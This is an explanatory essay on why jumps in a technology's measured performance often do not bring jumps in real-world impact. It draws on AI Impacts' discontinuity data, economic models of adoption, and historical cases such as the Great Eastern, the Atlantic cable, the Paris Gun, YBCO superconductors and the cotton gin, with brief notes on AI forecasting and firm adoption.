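# When a jump in a technology's performance is a jump in its effects, and when it is not

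## What does it mean for performance to jump, and for impact to jump?

A technology's performance and its effects on the world are separate quantities, and either can jump while the other barely changes. In 1987 physicists found a ceramic that carries electricity without resistance at 93 kelvin. The record a year earlier was 35 kelvin, and it had risen by less than half a kelvin a year on average since 1911. Nearly forty years later, hospital MRI scanners and particle accelerators still use the older kind of superconductor, which works only at much lower temperatures. The Douglas DC-3, an airliner that entered service in 1936, was developed from a smaller aircraft that had first flown two years earlier. Yet it was the first airliner to make a profit from passengers alone, and by the end of 1938 it carried 95 per cent of US commercial airline traffic, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight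 Commission's *The Douglas DC-3*.

A *performance metric* measures what a technology can do, such as an aircraft's speed, a bomb's explosive power per kilogram or a score on a test. A *discontinuity*, or jump, is a single step on a metric equal to many years of progress at the earlier rate. *Impact* is the change a technology makes in something people care about, such as output, trade, deaths or the result of a war. *Abrupt impact* is a large change in impact that happens in a short time compared with earlier changes.

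Much of the interest in the distinction comes from people trying to forecast AI. A steep rise in AI systems' capabilities as they approach and pass human ability (a *capabilities takeoff*) may or may not bring an equally steep rise in their effects on the world (an *impact takeoff*). It is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about the other.

### Counting a jump in years

Probably the largest collection of technological jumps belongs to AI Impacts, a research project that looks to history for evidence about how AI might develop. Its unit is the year, which works for bridges, guns and chess programs alike. In AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* the researchers take a series of records, work out the average progress per year up to the last one, and calculate how long progress at that rate would have taken to reach the new record. Then they subtract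 the years that actually went by:

size of jump = (new record − last record) ÷ (earlier progress per year) − years since the last record

The record superconducting temperature, for example, rose by 58 kelvin, from 35 to 93. Earlier progress had averaged 0.41 kelvin a year, so the rise equals about 141 years of progress at that rate. Subtracting the one year that had actually passed gives a jump of 140 years, the figure in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*. The subtraction keeps catching up from counting as a jump. If a metric stands still for a century and then makes the whole century's expected progress at once, the jump is zero.

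AI Impacts calls a step of ten to a hundred years of progress a moderate discontinuity and anything longer a large one. The researchers want at least two earlier records before they measure a step, since a single point has no trend. Sparse or jagged data can make almost any new point look surprising, so they call a jump "robust" only if they judge that it departs clearly from an established trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) had covered 38 trends by its last update in April 2020. Ten events had produced a large and robust jump in at least one of these trends, and 53 others had produced smaller or less certain jumps. The researchers looked for trends likely to contain jumps, so these figures are closer to an upper bound than to an average.

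The size of a jump, measured in years of progress at the earlier pace, depends heavily on the curve fitted to the earlier trend. AI Impacts fitted a straight line to the superconductor records. If we instead assume exponential growth from 4.2 kelvin in 1911 to 35 in 1986, the records rose by just under 3 per cent a year, and the step to 93 kelvin equals about 34 years of progress at that rate, which is still a jump but a moderate one. The choice of curve matters even more for the SS *Great Eastern*, a steamship of 1858 that weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. AI Impacts estimates that it was around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, which climbs towards infinity at a fixed date.

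Measuring jumps in years of progress is also odd when progress is fast. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, combines many AI tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a new model would have to beat the record by about 140 points, or ten years of progress, to count as even a moderate discontinuity. A sudden jump equal to three years of progress would not count, even though many people would notice it.

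### Why a first appearance does not count

The number of Xootr-brand scooters in the world went from zero to one on the first day of production. By the formula above, that is infinitely many years of progress in one step. Every metric that starts at zero has a moment like this, so AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities) treats such cases separately from breaks in an existing trend.

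A new kind of technology can still produce a jump if it does something older technologies already did. Nobody had sent a telegram across the Atlantic before 1858, but ships had carried messages across it for centuries. AI Impacts therefore measured the first transatlantic cable by how fast it could send a short message, and found a jump equal to 2,085 years of progress at the previous rate.

AI Impacts argues that even a wholly new technology nearly always has a trend to break, because a metric that matters is nearly always part of a broader one that people have been improving for a long time. The first aeroplane was already 40 feet wide, and nobody had worked up to it through smaller ones, so there was no earlier trend in aeroplane size. But a machine with a novel power to transform the economy would also make its owners much better at turning resources into profit, which is a very old measure.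 The argument seems mostly right, though it depends on somebody having looked at the broader measure, and the researchers allow that they may have missed effects on very broad ones.

### The chain from performance to impact

Several steps lie between a record and a change in how people live:

technical performance → usefulness for a task → adoption → effect on a sector → effect on a society

At any of the arrows a jump can flatten out, and at any of them a gradual rise can turn into a step.

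How useful a jump in performance is depends on the task. The first Atlantic cable took 16 hours to carry 98 words, and Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, points out that a ship would have been faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words. The cable was therefore two thousand years of progress for a merchant sending a single price, but no progress for a newspaper sending a long dispatch. AI systems show a similar gap between test scores and usefulness. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six AI models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the organisation's standard for an employee, including the two that ranked highest on its capabilities index.

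Conversely, a threshold in a task can turn gradual gains in performance into a jump in impact. Aeroplanes gained speed and range gradually from 1903, but until one could fly some 1,600 miles without landing, their speed did not help anyone cross the Atlantic faster. Alcock and Brown made the first non-stop crossing in 1919 at around four times the speed of the fastest liner, so sixteen years of small gains appeared in the transatlantic speed record all at once.

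A useful technology then has to find users, each with an *adoption threshold*, the level of performance or price at which switching is worthwhile. Adoption is slow when these thresholds vary widely, or when people already own something nearly as good. AI Impacts gives the example of a new software audio player. It can be copied to any number of machines, but it replaces players that are only a little worse, so people are in no hurry to switch. Airlines in 1936 had more reason to switch to the DC-3. They competed for the same passengers, and the plane let them make a profit without mail contracts or other government support. Most of the traffic moved to it within about two and a half years.

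A higher price can also keep a jump in performance from becoming a jump in value for money. AI Impacts imagines that guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets passed 500 metres a second. Gunmakers would try to reach that speed even if the faster gun cost nearly a hundred times as much to produce. Buyers would then get a far better gun at a far higher price, and value for money would hardly change. The argument holds only if gunmakers can foresee the threshold, and AI Impacts offers it as theory without much evidence. The price may also fall once the first maker has paid for the development, and buyers would then get the jump in value somewhat late.

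Even willing adopters often need other things, such as factories, trained staff, airfields or new rules, before a sector's output changes. Each of these is a *complementary input*, and one missing input can hold back the effect of all the rest for decades. Once the last input is in place, years of slow improvement in a machine may take effect everywhere at about the same time.

Whether a jump in one sector is also a jump for society as a whole depends mostly on the sector's size. US domestic airlines multiplied their passenger traffic about eightyfold between 1930 and 1946, but in 1946 they still carried only about six billion passenger-miles, compared with 59 billion by rail, excluding commuters (Barger, *Airlines*, 1951). War is an exception because it has a winner, and a side that slowly builds up a slight advantage may win suddenly.

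There is some evidence that jumps get rarer along the chain from performance to impact. AI Impacts separated metrics that are merely good to have, such as the size of a ship, from metrics close to the purpose of the whole effort, such as the amount of cotton one person can clean in a day. Among metrics for usable products, the 16 in the first group averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, while the six in the second averaged 0.3, none of them large. This evidence is only suggestive, because the second group is small and many of the jumps in the first come from a few long series on ships and tall buildings.

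### Four combinations

A metric can jump or rise smoothly, and the impact can be abrupt or gradual. All four pairings occur.

| | Abrupt impact | Gradual impact |
|---|---|---|
| **Metric jumps** | Atomic bomb, 1945: about 7,000 years of earlier progress in energy per unit of weight; one bomb could destroy a city | Superconductor, 1987: 140 years of earlier progress in temperature; little change in most uses for decades |
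| **Metric rises smoothly** | DC-3, 1936: an ordinary improvement on the DC-2; nearly all US airline traffic by the end of 1938 | Penicillin against syphilis, 1940s: no large jump found in the effectiveness of treatment; no jump in the trend of US deaths |

Two of these entries need qualifying. The bomb changed what a single aircraft could destroy, but how abruptly it changed war is disputed. Despite its fame, penicillin belongs where it is in the list because doctors already had a drug that worked against syphilis, and Grace found that the steepest fall in US deaths from the disease began slightly before penicillin could have been in wide use. Penicillin mainly made treatment easier on patients, because the older drug was terrible to take. AI Impacts looked only briefly at how well the treatments worked, so that part of the entry is less certain than the death figures.

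Whether an impact is abrupt also depends on the timescale. After the invention of the printing press, the doubling time of Western European book production fell from 104 years to 43. That was a sharp break from the preceding centuries, but a printer who worked for forty years would have seen output not quite double, and might reasonably have called it steady growth.

The choice of metric matters at least as much. The atomic bomb is one of the largest jumps on record in energy per unit of weight, but AI Impacts could not establish that it was any progress at all in cost for a given explosive power. Eli Whitney's 1793 cotton gin, which removed the seeds from cotton, was 10 to 25 years ahead of trend in pounds cleaned per person per day, but AI Impacts doubts that it made a large jump in cost. One can even choose a metric that produces a jump. AI Impacts gives the example of weekly seltzer deliveries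 from a particular shop to one researcher's street, which jumped around the time the household discovered that the shop was the cheapest.

The scale of a graph can affect how large a jump looks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, publishes a "time horizon" for each model, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. Epoch AI takes the logarithm of this number before looking for changes of pace, because progress then follows roughly a straight line. When the same progress is plotted in minutes, it curves upwards, and each new record is a bigger step than the ones before.

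Whether impact appears to jump also depends on the measure chosen, as the DC-3 shows. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission credits the aircraft with much of the growth in US air travel between 1935 and 1941, when passenger-miles rose more than fivefold. But in Barger's figures, domestic passenger traffic grew by a factor of 3.7 both from 1930 to 1935, before the DC-3 carried passengers, and from 1936 to 1941. The change was abrupt in the airlines' fleets and accounts but is hard to find in total traffic. Growth might have slowed if airlines had kept flying older aircraft, but we cannot tell from the totals alone.

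## How do users' different thresholds shape the speed of adoption?

US airlines probably switched to the DC-3 so quickly because they were so alike that a plane profitable for one was profitable for the others. Farms, factories and households differ much more, and a machine that is profitable on one farm may not be profitable on the next for another twenty years. Economists' simple model of how such differences make adoption fast or slow is called the threshold model or, after a statistical method, the probit model.

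### One smooth metric, two speeds

In the model, a technology has a quality q(t) that changes over time, and a lower price counts as higher quality. Every user has an adoption threshold and switches as soon as quality passes it. If F(q) is the share of users whose thresholds lie at or below q, then the share who have adopted at time t is

A(t) = F(q(t))

and adoption proceeds at the speed

dA/dt = f(q) × dq/dt

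where f is the density of thresholds, roughly the share of users whose thresholds lie within the next point of quality. Adoption is fast if quality is improving fast, or if it is passing through a level where many thresholds lie close together.

Suppose quality rises by one point a year, and users' thresholds follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on 50 points. If the standard deviation is 10 points, the middle 80 per cent of users have thresholds between 37 and 63. Quality takes about 26 years to cross that range, and only 4 per cent of users switch in the busiest year. If the standard deviation is 1 point, the range runs from 48.7 to 51.3. Quality, still rising by one point a year, crosses it in under three years, and 38 per cent of users switch in the busiest year.

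Now suppose quality leaps ten points overnight. That is ten years of progress, just enough to count as a moderate discontinuity. Its effect on adoption depends on where it starts:

| Leap in quality | Adoption, thresholds far apart (standard deviation 10) | Adoption, thresholds close together (standard deviation 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 30 | 0.1% to 2% | 0% to 0% |
| 38 to 48 | 12% to 42% | 0% to 2% |
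| 45 to 55 | 31% to 69% | 0% to 100% |
| 60 to 70 | 84% to 98% | 100% to 100% |

When most users' thresholds lie close together just above 48, a jump in performance from 38 to 48 leads few users to switch and looks like a failure. Four years of ordinary progress then bring in nearly everybody. People would probably credit those last small improvements, but without the jump the same users would have switched ten years later.

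Real users adopt more slowly than this because many wait for their old machine to wear out. If a tenth of the remaining users switch each year, adoption takes 22 years to reach 90 per cent, even if the new product already exceeds everyone's threshold. The economist H. Peyton Young calls this inertia. In *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations* (2006), he proves that under inertia alone, adoption is fastest at the start and slows from then on, however much people differ in how long they wait. Inertia alone therefore never produces the familiar S-shaped diffusion curve.

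Young also points out that the threshold model can fit any rising adoption curve if we choose F and q freely. It therefore predicts nothing until somebody measures the thresholds or the quality separately from adoption. Two studies of American farming came fairly close to doing so.

### Hybrid corn

Hybrid corn, which breeders produce by crossing different inbred lines, yielded about 15 to 20 per cent more than ordinary corn. American farmers began to plant it on a large scale in the 1930s. In *Hybrid Corn* (1957), Griliches fitted a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the share of corn land under hybrid seed in each state and crop-reporting district. This let him describe adoption in each area with three numbers for when it began, how steeply it rose and where it levelled off. He summarised the results in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960).

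The slope was steeper where hybrids were more profitable. Hybrids raised yields by about the same percentage everywhere, so they were worth more on good land. A farmer getting 50 bushels an acre gained 7.5 to 10 bushels, while one getting 20 gained only 3 or 4. A slope of 1.0 on Griliches's scale meant that an area went from 12 to 88 per cent hybrid in four years, and a slope of 0.5 meant that it took eight. The steepest slopes were in and around Iowa, and the flattest were in parts of the Southeast and the Mississippi Delta. Yield per acre and corn acres per farm together explained much of the variation.

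Seed producers mostly determined when farmers in each area began planting hybrid corn. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each locality, and companies went first to the places where they expected to sell the most seed. Parts of Iowa and Illinois had a tenth of their corn land under hybrids in 1936, but parts of Alabama and Georgia did not reach that level until after 1948. Southern farmers started late mainly because nobody had offered them good hybrids earlier.

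The levels at which adoption stopped are perhaps the best evidence for thresholds. By 1959 most of the Corn Belt was close to 100 per cent hybrid. In the western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas, adoption had settled at 30 to 60 per cent, because yields were low and erratic, and hybrid seed was profitable only on the better or irrigated land. Ignorance is an unlikely explanation, since farmers there had plenty of time to hear about hybrids.

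Griliches, however, attributed the slopes to farmers' doubts about the new seed rather than to fixed thresholds. He thought farmers convinced themselves faster when the gain was large. Almost none planted only hybrid corn the first time they tried it. In his curves, adoption also rises simply because time passes. In the *Introduction to "R&D and Productivity"* (1998), he wrote that he had not been "entirely happy" with this, and that in an appendix to his thesis he had tried a model in which better yields and cheaper seed drove adoption.

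In *Adoption of Hybrid Corn*, Sutch argues that the droughts of 1934 and especially 1936 led later adopters to follow the pioneers, and that better varieties then kept adoption growing. He gives both factors more weight than Griliches did. On Sutch's account, the value of switching kept changing, as the threshold model requires.

The speed of adoption also depends on how large an area we look at. David (2003), in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth*, notes that a single adoption curve for the whole country would be far more drawn out than the curves for individual states. Iowa's fields changed within a few years, but the national average moved slowly because other states started much later.

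### The reaper

Paul David had developed his own version of the threshold model in 1966, to explain why Midwestern farmers were slow to buy the mechanical reaper, a horse-drawn machine for cutting grain. A reaper cost the same however much land a farmer had, but it saved wages on every acre. It therefore paid only above a certain size:

break-even acreage = yearly cost of the machine ÷ wages saved per acre

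If a reaper cost 20 dollars a year and saved 50 cents an acre, a farmer would need 40 acres of grain to break even. If wages rose and the saving went up to 60 cents, about 33 acres would be enough. In David's account, farmers with too little grain could know all about the reaper and still be right not to buy one.

David argued that the break-even acreage fell in the 1850s while farms were growing. Labour became more expensive relative to machines, partly because railroad builders were hiring so many men, according to the Richmond Fed's account of the debate. Cyrus McCormick had also improved his original 1834 design. By David's estimates, the break-even size was about 21 acres above the average farm's grain acreage in 1849–53, but only about 5 acres above it in the next four years. The narrowing gap is consistent with the surge in sales, but the average is weak evidence because the number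 of buyers depends on how many farms are larger than the break-even size, which can differ greatly between two regions with the same average.

Later evidence weakened the assumption that each farmer decided alone. Olmstead and Rhode (1995), in *Beyond the Threshold*, collected data on buyers of early reapers and found a surprising number of small farmers among them. Neighbours shared machines, and farmers could hire out their reapers' services in local markets. A farmer with 20 acres could then make a reaper pay by cutting a neighbour's 20 acres as well. Costs could still have mattered as David supposed, but the relevant acreage was all the land a reaper cut, which could span several farms.

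The distribution of thresholds may also change. In *The Diffusion of the Tractor in American Agriculture*, Olmstead and Rhode found that larger farms were more likely to adopt tractors and that tractors made farms larger. Early adoption can therefore push other users towards their thresholds, and a forecaster who measures the thresholds at the start may underestimate how fast adoption will be.

### When people copy one another

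Adoption can also follow an S-curve if the technology never improves and all users have the same needs. It is enough that they hear about it from one another. In the contagion model that Frank Bass introduced to marketing in 1969, people who have not yet adopted learn of a product from those who have, at a rate *i*, and from outside sources such as advertising, at a rate *e*:

dA/dt = (i × A + e) × (1 − A)

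Adoption is fastest somewhere in the middle, because at first there are few adopters to spread the news and at the end there are few people left to tell. With i = 0.75 and e = 0.0025 a year, a product whose performance never changes takes nearly five years to reach 10 per cent adoption and then under six more to reach 90 per cent. Edwin Mansfield used a similar argument in 1961 to justify fitting logistic curves to the spread of industrial machinery.

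If contagion limits the speed of adoption, a jump in performance will not cause an equally sudden jump in use, because news of the improvement still has to spread. Use may also take off years after the last improvement, with no technical change at the time to explain it.

People may also wait for others to adopt a product even when they know all about it. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled this in 1978 by giving each person a *social threshold*, the share of the group that must have adopted before that person will. People with a threshold of zero adopt first. This meets the thresholds of some others, who adopt in the next round, and so on. If F(b) is the share of people whose threshold is at most b, adoption stops at the first level where F(b) = b, because everyone whose threshold has been reached has already adopted.

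Whether a technology spreads through a group can depend on one person's threshold. Suppose that in a group of a hundred people, one will adopt unprompted, another after seeing one adopter, another after seeing two, and so on up to ninety-nine. Everyone eventually adopts. But if the second person waits for two adopters instead of one, adoption stops after the first person. A survey of attitudes would show almost no difference between the two groups.

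In a later version of his paper, Young compares two larger groups. In both, about 16 per cent of people will adopt without waiting for anyone. In the first group, the social thresholds centre on 50 per cent and vary widely, and adoption stops at half the population. In the second, they centre on 10 per cent and vary less, and everyone adopts.

A gradual improvement can take a group from little adoption to almost complete adoption if people will try a better product when fewer others are using it. Suppose people's social thresholds, meaning the share of the group that must adopt before they do, follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If the average threshold is 37 per cent, adoption stops at about 6 per cent of the group. If the average falls to 35 per cent, adoption continues until practically everyone has joined. In the ordinary threshold model, such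 a small change would have so large an effect only if users were very alike. Here they can differ a good deal, because each new adopter helps to bring in the next.

### Why the S-curve is not enough

An S-shaped curve fits nearly all of these stories. David gives a neat demonstration. Suppose the odds that a farm is larger than z acres fall in proportion to z to the power k, and the break-even size shrinks at a rate r each year. The odds of adoption then grow at the constant rate k × r, so that

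ln[A ÷ (1 − A)] = k × r × t + constant

This is a logistic curve, the same one that contagion produces when news comes only from earlier adopters. With k = 2 and a break-even size that shrinks by 10 per cent a year, adoption follows exactly the path of a contagion process with i = 0.2, even though users are waiting for a cheaper machine rather than for news. David adds that one cannot infer an innovation's profitability from the steepness of such a curve, which is a problem for anyone who interprets Griliches's slopes that way.

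Young tells these explanations apart by how adoption speeds up and slows down, especially near the start. Under contagion, adoption cannot accelerate after half the population has joined, whatever the mixture of well-connected and isolated people, but under social thresholds it can, and its early growth may be faster than exponential. When people learn from the accumulated results of earlier adopters, adoption always slows down at first, because a few optimists start the process and their experience takes time to build up. The ordinary threshold model produces a recognisable pattern only with an assumption about how fast the technology improves. If quality rises steadily and thresholds follow a normal distribution, the proportional rate at which adoption accelerates falls throughout.

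These differences are real but hard to see. Young plots two S-curves that look almost the same, one from a Bass model and one that no contagion process could produce. To tell them apart, a researcher needs frequent and accurate counts from the early years, when there are few adopters and the records are usually poor. Young's results also assume that people meet at random in a large population, and he does not consider them a substitute for good data on individuals. In the case of the reaper, records of individual buyers showed that small farmers were sharing machines, which a curve of total sales could not have shown.

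### Which firms use AI

AI use varies widely with firms' size and sector. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17 and 20 per cent of US businesses used AI from mid-December 2025 to early May 2026, and that between 20 and 23 per cent expected to be using it within six months. Your AI Reference (2026), which summarises the bureau's figures, puts the share in early May at 37 per cent among firms with at least 250 employees, below 20 per cent among those with four or fewer, and almost 40 per cent in the information sector. The share among firms with fewer than 20 workers had hardly changed since December. Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size* shows much the same gap in August, when about a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest used AI.

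At the beginning of 2025 about 9 per cent of firms planned to use AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) notes that actual use was in line with this by the end of June. Use appears to have roughly doubled by the following spring, but some of the increase comes from a change in the survey's wording. In November 2025 the Census Bureau changed its question from AI used in "producing goods or services" to AI used in any business function.

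David's reasoning about the reaper would lead us to expect the gap between large and small firms. Choosing a system, securing it and training people to use it all have some fixed costs, which a large firm can spread over more work. Contagion could produce the same gap, because a large firm has more employees who might hear about AI. Part of the gap may also come from counting a firm as a user if it uses AI in even one function, since large firms have more functions. We cannot tell from the survey totals alone how much each contributes.

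It is also unclear how widely thresholds vary. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index has been rising fast, while the share of firms using AI rose by at most three percentage points between December and May. Thresholds may differ widely, as in the slow version of the worked example, or most may lie well above what today's systems offer. Firms may also care about things the index does not measure, such as reliability or the cost of changing how they work.

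The share of firms using AI is only one measure of adoption. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, puts that share at 18 per cent for November 2025 to January 2026, but at 32 per cent when firms are weighted by number of employees. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, it was 50 to 60 per cent. Most firms that had adopted AI still used it narrowly, much as Iowa's farmers first tried hybrid seed on part of their land, with 57 per cent using it in three business functions or fewer.

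## Why did many record-breaking machines and materials change so little?

The threshold model combines everything a user cares about into one number, quality. A record usually concerns only one component of quality, and engineers can often improve one component by making others worse. Suppose a new machine does a record amount of work per run, five times as much as the old one, but wears out after a fifth as many runs and costs twice as much. It does the same total work over its lifetime as the old machine, so its owner gets half as much work per dollar.

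Four of the largest jumps in AI Impacts' collection had drawbacks of this kind.

### The *Great Eastern*

Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed the *Great Eastern* to carry 4,000 passengers from England to Australia without stopping for coal. Its weight was some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. At 211 metres, it was not quite twice as long as earlier ships, so Sempere's *Discontinuous Progress* estimates the jump in length at only about 40 years. For ships of the same shape, weight grows with the cube of length, so a modest record in length becomes an enormous record in weight.

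Too few people wanted to travel to the Far East, so the owners put the ship on the Atlantic, where it had to compete with faster vessels. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019), the company expected $700,000 in revenue from the ship's first American venture but received $120,000, against running costs of $72,000. The company also owed $5,000 a day in interest, so the surplus covered less than ten days of interest. Grace (2020) adds that the owners never filled the cargo holds, and that when a rock tore an 83-foot gash in the hull, no dry dock in the United States was large enough for the repair.

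Other shipping lines had little reason to copy the *Great Eastern*. The *City of Paris*, a liner completed in 1889, measured 10,499 gross tons against the *Great Eastern*'s 18,915, according to The Great Ocean Liners' *The Evolution of Size*. Nobody built a ship longer than the *Great Eastern* until 1899, or one of greater tonnage until 1901. Its owners eventually found a job that needed its huge hold, carrying some 2,000 miles of telegraph cable across the Atlantic in 1866.

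### Two Atlantic cables

Smaller ships had laid the first working Atlantic cable in 1858, which was 2,085 years ahead of trend for a short message. Queen Victoria's message took 16 hours to cross, and President Buchanan's 149-word reply took ten hours, according to Conversable Economist's *When information flows became fast* (2018). Sending a message by ship and land took twelve days, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (2017).

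The speed record did not measure how much the cable could carry or how long it would last. The cable's insulation deteriorated, and it failed after about six weeks. Even if operators had transmitted nonstop at the pace of Buchanan's reply, they would have sent only about 15,000 words in that time, or some fifty pages of a paperback.

The failure probably also delayed a better cable. The public lost confidence, and Cyrus Field, the American businessman behind the project, could not raise the money to try again until 1864. The next cable snapped in 1865 after the crew had laid more than a thousand miles of it. The 1866 cable held, and The Durango Herald reports that it was profitable right away.

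AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* counts the 1866 cable as a jump of 1,335 years, which is smaller than the jump for the 1858 cable that failed within weeks. But when AI Impacts multiplied how much information people could send by how far they could send it, it found no jump of more than ten years between 1840 and 2015.

### The Paris Gun

In March 1918 the German military began shelling Paris from 120 kilometres away. The shells rose to 42.3 kilometres, and AI Impacts' *Historic trends in altitude* (2018) estimates that this was 227 years ahead of the trend in the height reached by any human-made object.

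That figure is probably too high. AI Impacts warns that its altitude records are likely to be incomplete, and it seems to have missed some weather balloons. One launched from Huron, South Dakota, reached 30.4 kilometres in 1910, and an observatory at Pavia in Italy soon reported that one had reached 37 kilometres. If we include these balloons and average the progress since the 1803 balloon record, the gun was between 12 and 47 years ahead of trend, depending on whether we believe the Italian report.

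The gun's long range limited its explosive power, barrel life and accuracy. The shell weighed about 100 kilograms but could hold only 8 kilograms of explosive because it had to survive such violent acceleration. Each shot also wore away the inside of the barrel. Porter (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, explains that the crew had to fire numbered shells in order, each slightly wider than the last, and that the barrel went back to the factory for reboring after 60 rounds. Porter counts almost 370 shots, of which only 183 landed inside Paris.

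Grundhauser (2020), in *Avoiding the Paris Gun Trap*, gives French figures of about 351 explosions of the gun's shells in and around Paris. Each shell carried 8 kilograms of explosive, so the total was less than three tonnes in twenty weeks. The shells killed 256 people and wounded 620, and one hit on a crowded church on Good Friday caused about a third of the deaths.

The gun's designer, Fritz Rausenberger, had expected only a psychological effect, and only after weeks or months of continuous fire. Grundhauser argues that Parisians soon returned to their routines and that the deaths in the church hardened their resolve. Much of his evidence comes from the *New York Times*, which had reasons to report high spirits in an allied capital, but France did not give in. A US Army board concluded after the war that such guns had "no military value".

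Grace suggests that a gun like this may have been possible for some time before anyone thought it worth building. If so, it set its record more because the German command wanted such a gun in 1918 than because gunmaking had suddenly advanced.

### The superconductor

The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, or YBCO, surprised scientists in 1987. It was the first known material to lose its electrical resistance above 77 kelvin, the boiling point of liquid nitrogen, which is far cheaper than the liquid helium that cools most older superconductors. Many people expected cheap superconducting cables and magnets to follow.

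The record temperature, however, is only the point at which resistance disappears when the material carries very little current. A useful wire must also bend, run for long distances and carry a large current. In a magnet it must do all this inside a strong magnetic field.

YBCO is a ceramic and cracks easily. Niobium-titanium, the standard material in MRI scanners, is a metal alloy that manufacturers can draw into long, thin wire.

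An ordinary piece of YBCO consists of many small crystals. When neighbouring crystals are tilted more than a few degrees relative to each other, far less current can cross the boundary between them. Manufacturers therefore have to align the crystals almost perfectly along the whole length of the wire.

Manufacturers solved this problem with a tape. They coat a thin metal strip with several other layers and then with a film of superconductor whose crystals all point in nearly the same direction. The film is usually a few thousandths of a millimetre thick, which is thin enough to bend with the metal. But making the tape is slow and exacting, and it has remained much more expensive than niobium-titanium wire that carries the same current.

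Strong magnetic fields also bring back resistance. The field enters the material as tiny whirlpools of current called vortices. The main current pushes them sideways, and their movement wastes energy. Manufacturers add small defects to hold the vortices in place, but near 77 kelvin heat shakes many vortices loose. The defects also have to be the right kind. Gambino, Di Eugenio and colleagues (2026), in *The diffusion-driven orthorhombic to tetragonal transition in YBa2Cu3O7*, note that defects can substantially degrade or even suppress superconductivity in YBCO.

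For these reasons, the most promising use of YBCO so far is at temperatures well below its record temperature. At about 20 kelvin, tape made from it or its close relatives carries large currents in magnetic fields too strong for niobium-titanium. In 2017 the US National High Magnetic Field Laboratory used YBCO tape for the inner coils of a magnet that reached 32 tesla, more than ten times the field of a typical hospital scanner. In 2021 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the company Commonwealth Fusion Systems tested a large fusion reactor magnet, containing more than 250 kilometres of tape, at 20 tesla.

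Stronger magnets are valuable in fusion because the output of a reactor of a given size rises roughly with the fourth power of the magnetic field, so doubling the field could give about sixteen times the output. Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building a demonstration reactor around such magnets, and Gambino and colleagues describe renewed interest in YBCO's family of materials for next-generation magnets. But no fusion plant yet supplies electricity to customers. If YBCO does transform energy, it will be because of the magnetic fields it can withstand, and it will happen forty years or more after its temperature record.

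### Product features and other metrics

The 16 "product features" in AI Impacts' collection, such as the sizes of ships, had 73 jumps, or 4.6 per trend. The other 22 trends had 15 jumps, or 0.7 per trend. Product features averaged 2.0 large jumps per trend, and the other trends averaged 0.3. (Grace gives the total number of trends as 37 at the start of the post, but the two groups add up to 38, as does AI Impacts' own table.)

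We would expect this if it is easier to greatly improve one feature than a whole product, but a few trends account for much of the difference. Thirteen of the 16 product features had at least one jump, compared with seven of the other 22 trends. Product features were about two and a half times as likely to have any jumps, and the rest of the gap comes from trends that jumped repeatedly. Two series on Royal Navy ships contain 17 of the 73 jumps. If we fit a hyperbolic curve to those series, all 17 disappear and the average falls to 3.5 jumps per product feature, still about five times the average for the other trends.

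The other 22 trends are also mixed. They include technical records such as the highest superconducting temperature, so YBCO's 140-year jump belongs to the group with fewer jumps. Only three of the trends measured benefits relative to costs, as the real price of books does. None of the three jumped, but Grace points out that they were particularly hard to measure, so the researchers could more easily have missed a jump.

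### The cotton gin

Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 is famous for its effects, but its performance hardly stands out from the earlier trend. US cotton exports grew from less than 150,000 pounds before the gin to more than 18 million by the turn of the century, according to the Bill of Rights Institute's *Eli Whitney and the Cotton Gin*. The Eli Whitney Museum's *The Cotton Gin and Its Legacies* links the cotton boom to a massive increase in slavery in the American South, the expulsion of Native American tribes and, eventually, the Civil War.

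Grace does not consider the jump of 10 to 25 years from Whitney's cotton gin robust, because the records are so poor. In AI Impacts' *Effect of Eli Whitney’s cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning*, two obscure earlier gins, from 1747 and 1788, each appear to be jumps of more than a thousand years, but missing data could easily explain both.

Whitney's cotton gin looks more revolutionary when compared with hand work than with the roller gins many planters already had. *The Disaster of Innovation*, an article for history teachers, contrasts cleaning more than 50 pounds a day by gin with hours of hand work for a single pound. Roller gins, which pinched the fibre away from the seed, produced better fibre than Whitney's machine did. His gin's advantage was that it could quickly clean short-staple cotton, which was easier to grow but hard to process. Many growers had lacked a fast way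 to clean this cotton, and most plantations had one of the new gins within five years.

It is less clear how much of the boom the gin caused. AI Impacts finds that US cotton production was growing about as fast just before 1793 as just after. This is evidence that the gin didn't start the boom, but the figures begin only in 1790, and growth might have stalled without a better gin. Foot-powered roller gins also stayed in use until the mid-1860s, so the new machine cannot have been better for everyone. *Re-Evaluating the Cotton Gin in the Antebellum US South*, a poster for a 2026 history conference, notes that very few historians have seriously studied the gin itself.

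### How often does a record change little?

We cannot infer from AI Impacts' collection how often a jump in performance has little effect, because the researchers went looking for jumps. People may also notice jumps in size or height more readily than jumps in value for money, which could exaggerate the difference between product features and other metrics.

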